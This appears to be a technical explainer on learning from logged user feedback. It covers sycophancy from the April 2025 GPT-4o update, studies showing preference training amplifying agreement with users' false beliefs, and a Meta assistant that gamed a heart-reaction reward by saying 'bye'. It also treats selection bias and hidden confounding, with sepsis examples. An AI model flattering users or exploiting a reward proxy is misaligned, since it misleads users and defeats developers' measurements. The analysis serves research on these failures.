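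It also matters why an action is missing from the data. Doctors follow guidelines that rule out clot-dissolving drugs for patients who arrive too late, so the data lacks such cases. That gap is no reason to break the rule in ordinary care. Testing the treatment would require a controlled trial with patients' consent and independent oversight. An AI developer can often ask paid raters to compare risky responses without showing the responses to anyone who might act on them. If the raters' comparisons wouldn't reveal the harm, it is safer to keep the old policy or leave the decision to a qualified person.

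## Which faults in logged feedback does caution about coverage leave in place?

Trying a rare reply on more users shows how often they accept it, but not whether it helps them. Confidence bounds, penalties and ensembles all treat a reply as safe once the log holds enough records of it. If people rate the reply too highly, more records make its estimated value more precise but leave it too high.

Suppose users accept reply B 70% of the time, but would accept it only 55% of the time if it didn't flatter them. Reply A, which they accept 63% of the time, is then the better reply. In the log of 1,000 requests, B's lower bound is barely above A's. With 100,000 requests and observed rates equal to the true ones, the lower bounds are about 0.685 for B and 0.625 for A, so the larger log widens the margin by which a cautious learner favors the worse reply.

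### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case of this kind involving sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so we can't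 tell how much the ratings alone contributed.

Poor coverage doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the problem. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which gave OpenAI fresh feedback on the model's own responses. Those users seemed to like it. The offline evaluations generally looked good too, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

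The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give hands-on testing more weight, and block launches over behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good.

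### Would a better signal from users help?

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But long-term measures can favour flattery too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality than replies that challenged them, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more inclined to return for advice. In one of these two, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Afterwards, those who got the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

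Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, found something similar with a mental health chatbot and simulated users. Choosing responses only by how likely users were to agree with them achieved 95% of the gain in predicted return visits achieved by a mix of 26 signals. Users also wrote shorter messages when policies optimized for signals of this kind. They showed fewer signs of distress, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to users disclosing less, not feeling better.

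Training a policy on a reward model can make it behave badly even when the model predicts the feedback very well. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI assistant's messages would get a "Love" (heart) reaction. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in reactions from real users. They then trained new versions with different weights on the predicted reaction and tested each live on at least a million prompts.

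| Weight on predicted reaction | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version therefore began saying goodbye for no reason. A lower confidence bound would not have prevented this, because messages containing "bye" really did get more hearts.

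### How training enlarges a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this problem assuming unlimited comparisons, which rules out sampling error. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that don't. Training with a KL penalty makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher for the agreeing responses than for the others, where r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

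Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters' bias gives every agreeing response a reward 0.2 higher than every correcting one. With β = 0.1, training under a KL penalty raises the rate of agreement to 65%, while training under a chi-squared penalty raises it to 36%. The more cautious penalty makes the increase smaller but doesn't reverse it, because both kinds of response are common and the worse kind gets the higher reward.

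Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favor agreeing with the user over correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

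They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to keep agreement at the starting model's level. In the example above, the penalty is 0.2. This remedy requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, which is hard when users only hint at what they think, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from human preferences. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable response in a pair than the less agreeable one. Across three sets of human comparisons, the gap was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, it was 23.4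 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The bias therefore depends on who does the rating and what they are asked, and an average over the whole log can hide it.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three open models, using three benchmarks. After imitation training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. This is consistent with rewards that favour agreement on some prompts and disfavour it on others. The reference model may therefore already be sycophantic, in which case a penalty for moving away from it helps preserve the sycophancy.

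The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy at picking the preferred response, may not reveal bad labels either. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed this accuracy.

### When most users don't respond

The three-reply log has a reaction to every reply, but real users rate very few. In the Meta study, about 0.1% of messages got a Love reaction. Han and colleagues labelled all the others 0, so their model predicted how often people react rather than how satisfied they are. It sometimes scored justified refusals low because people rarely give refusals a Love reaction.

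Suppose users rate 100 of 1,000 replies, and 80 of the ratings are positive. True approval would be 8% if the other 900 replies all left users dissatisfied, and 98% if they all left users satisfied. Ten times as many replies with the same proportions would give the same range. A confidence interval for the 80% leaves out this uncertainty because it measures only how precisely we know the opinion of people who rate.

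How we treat silence can also reverse a comparison. Suppose users of a second version of the assistant rate 200 of 1,000 replies, 120 of them positively. If we count silence as disapproval, the second version has the higher approval rate, 12% to 8%, but if we ignore silence, the first does, 80% to 60%.

To narrow the range, we need an assumption about who rates. If dissatisfied users are k times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, approval of the first version is 4k/(4k + 1). The same log is consistent with k = 1, k = 5 and k = 1/5, which give approval of 80%, 95% and 44%.

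Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested this in a simulation that treated GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that grouped conversations by topic but had only weak prior information about response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points. With a rough prior for how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points. Morandi and Viswanathan write that a company can get both figures from its own feedback channel. But the counts in the example above are the same for every k, so a correction also depends on an assumption about the people who gave no feedback.

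### Estimating who rates: a health-coaching study

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, model the ratings' propensities as well as the actions'. Seven students used a health coach built on a language model and gave its responses one to five stars. The researchers wanted to know from the log when the coach should use tools, such as web search or code, and how detailed its answers should be. Each turn contributes

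r̂(x, π) + (m/p̂) · w · (r − r̂(x, a))

This is the doubly robust formula with the residual also multiplied by m/p̂, where m is 1 if the user rated the turn and 0 otherwise, and p̂ is the estimated probability of a rating. If that probability is 50% and the importance weight w is 2, a rated turn's residual is multiplied by four. An unrated turn contributes only the outcome model's prediction.

The students rated 280 of 350 turns. Given one rated and one unrated turn, the rating model would pick out the rated one about 71% of the time (AUC 0.712), so the two kinds of turn differ in ways that the log records. Ozolcer and Bae capped the importance weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. They hadn't stored the coach's own propensities, so they had to estimate those too, and were off on average by about 16 percentage points for tool use and 5 for style.

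These diagnostics can't show whether users who gave no rating were less satisfied than users who looked the same in the log but gave one. If annoyed users stopped rating, the correction wouldn't account for their dissatisfaction. Among rated turns, responses with tools averaged 4.02 stars and those without averaged 4.38. If users left a fifth of each kind unrated, the averages for all turns could be anywhere from 3.4 to 4.2 with tools and from 3.7 to 4.5 without, so responses with tools could actually have the higher average.

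The policy of always using a tool got the highest total score, 0.30 against 0.04 for never using one, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.52. Yet its estimated satisfaction was 1.4 standard deviations lower among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. That is a good reason to look beyond averages, but the study divides seven people into four groups, so at least one group is a single person. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge the small sample, but seven users are too few to support their view that the method is stable enough to guide changes without new user trials.

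### Hidden reasons for an action

A log can also mislead when it omits something known to whoever chose the actions. The best-known example is the treatment of sepsis, an extreme response to infection. Several research groups have used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, to learn policies for giving fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) points out that doctors probably based these treatments partly on information missing from the database. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) notes that emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital.

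In an invented example, 1,000 patients have identical records, but half look sicker at the bedside, and doctors give those patients the drug more often.

| Patients | Share given the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 who look sicker | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 500 who look less sick | 20% | 95% | 90% |
| All 1,000, as recorded | 50% | 67% | 82% |

The drug helps both groups, but in the records it appears to lower survival by 15 points. Coverage is excellent, since half the patients got each option and every importance weight is 2. A doubly robust estimate is also wrong, because its outcome model and propensities use only the recorded history. A lower confidence bound favours withholding the drug, and the case for withholding it appears stronger as more patients are added.

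An assistant's log doesn't have this problem if the assistant chose its replies at random, with probabilities that depended only on what the log stores. The problem returns if the log omits something the assistant used, such as its memory of a user, or if people chose the actions. For example, someone may take over a robot because they see an obstacle its sensors missed.

Comparisons of responses can also have hidden causes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, consider users who rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and like them. A reward model trained without information about the user may learn to favor jargon for everyone who asks such questions. Adjusting for expertise would help, but only if the log records it and covers both experts and laypeople rating both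 kinds of answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that letting people rate answers to their own prompts also increases sycophancy, since a rater who shares the prompt's misconception will prefer an answer that agrees with it.

### Taking the worst case over hidden bias

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption that nothing is hidden with a limit on how much the hidden factors matter. A common version chooses a number Γ of at least 1 and assumes that, for every patient, the odds of treatment given everything the doctor knew are within a factor of Γ of the odds given the record alone. The analyst then reports the lowest and highest values that the allowed importance weights can produce.

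In the example, the recorded odds are even, so each weight can be anywhere from 1 + 1/Γ to 1 + Γ instead of exactly 2. The weights for each option must still add up to 1,000 patients.

| Γ | Survival if everyone gets the drug | Survival if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| 1.5 | 58.8–72.5% | 77.5–85.0% |
| 2 | 50.5–75.3% | 73.0–86.5% |
| 4 | 41.9–79.4% | 55.0–88.8% |

The ranges begin to overlap when Γ is about 1.8, and beyond that the records no longer show that withholding the drug is better. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions* proposes using this threshold to certify how robust a choice of policy is. In the example, doctors' hidden knowledge changed the odds fourfold, so only the last row contains the true survival rates, 77.5% with the drug and 70% without. An analyst who thought a doctor's impression could easily double the odds would already have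 reason not to withhold the drug.

As with a lower confidence bound, the learner can pick the policy with the highest worst-case value, and the same three-step proof applies if the ranges contain the true values. A careful analysis needs both these ranges and a margin for sampling error. The sampling margin comes from the log and shrinks as the log grows, but Γ has to come from outside knowledge, such as what doctors say they look for, and a million patients with the same proportions would give the same table.

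The ranges can quickly become too wide to be useful over a sequence of decisions. With Γ = 1.5 at each of ten steps, hidden bias could change a weight by a factor of up to 58. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* therefore assumes that hidden bias affects only one decision, which gave informative ranges in examples on autism and sepsis. A simpler bound was so wide that almost no choice could be certified, even with negligible hidden bias.

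A learner that allows for a lot of hidden bias may also stop learning. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) reports that an earlier method by Kallus and Zhou, which looks for improvements over a baseline policy, quickly falls back on it as Γ, the amount of hidden bias allowed for, grows. The paper's own method uses the tightest possible ranges and did better for most values of Γ, but its performance deteriorated when Γ was very small.

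Allowing for bias doesn't by itself solve the problem of the flattering reply. Suppose flattery may have raised any reply's acceptance rate by up to 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from all three lower bounds leaves their order unchanged, so the learner still picks B. A more careful rule would switch only to a policy that beats the old one even in the worst case. This rule keeps the old policy, because B's 74% might really be 59%, below A's 63%, and C's sampling margin still rules it out. That would be the right decision if B does flatter people, but not if B is simply better. Finding out requires different evidence, such as whether the reply solved the user's problem.
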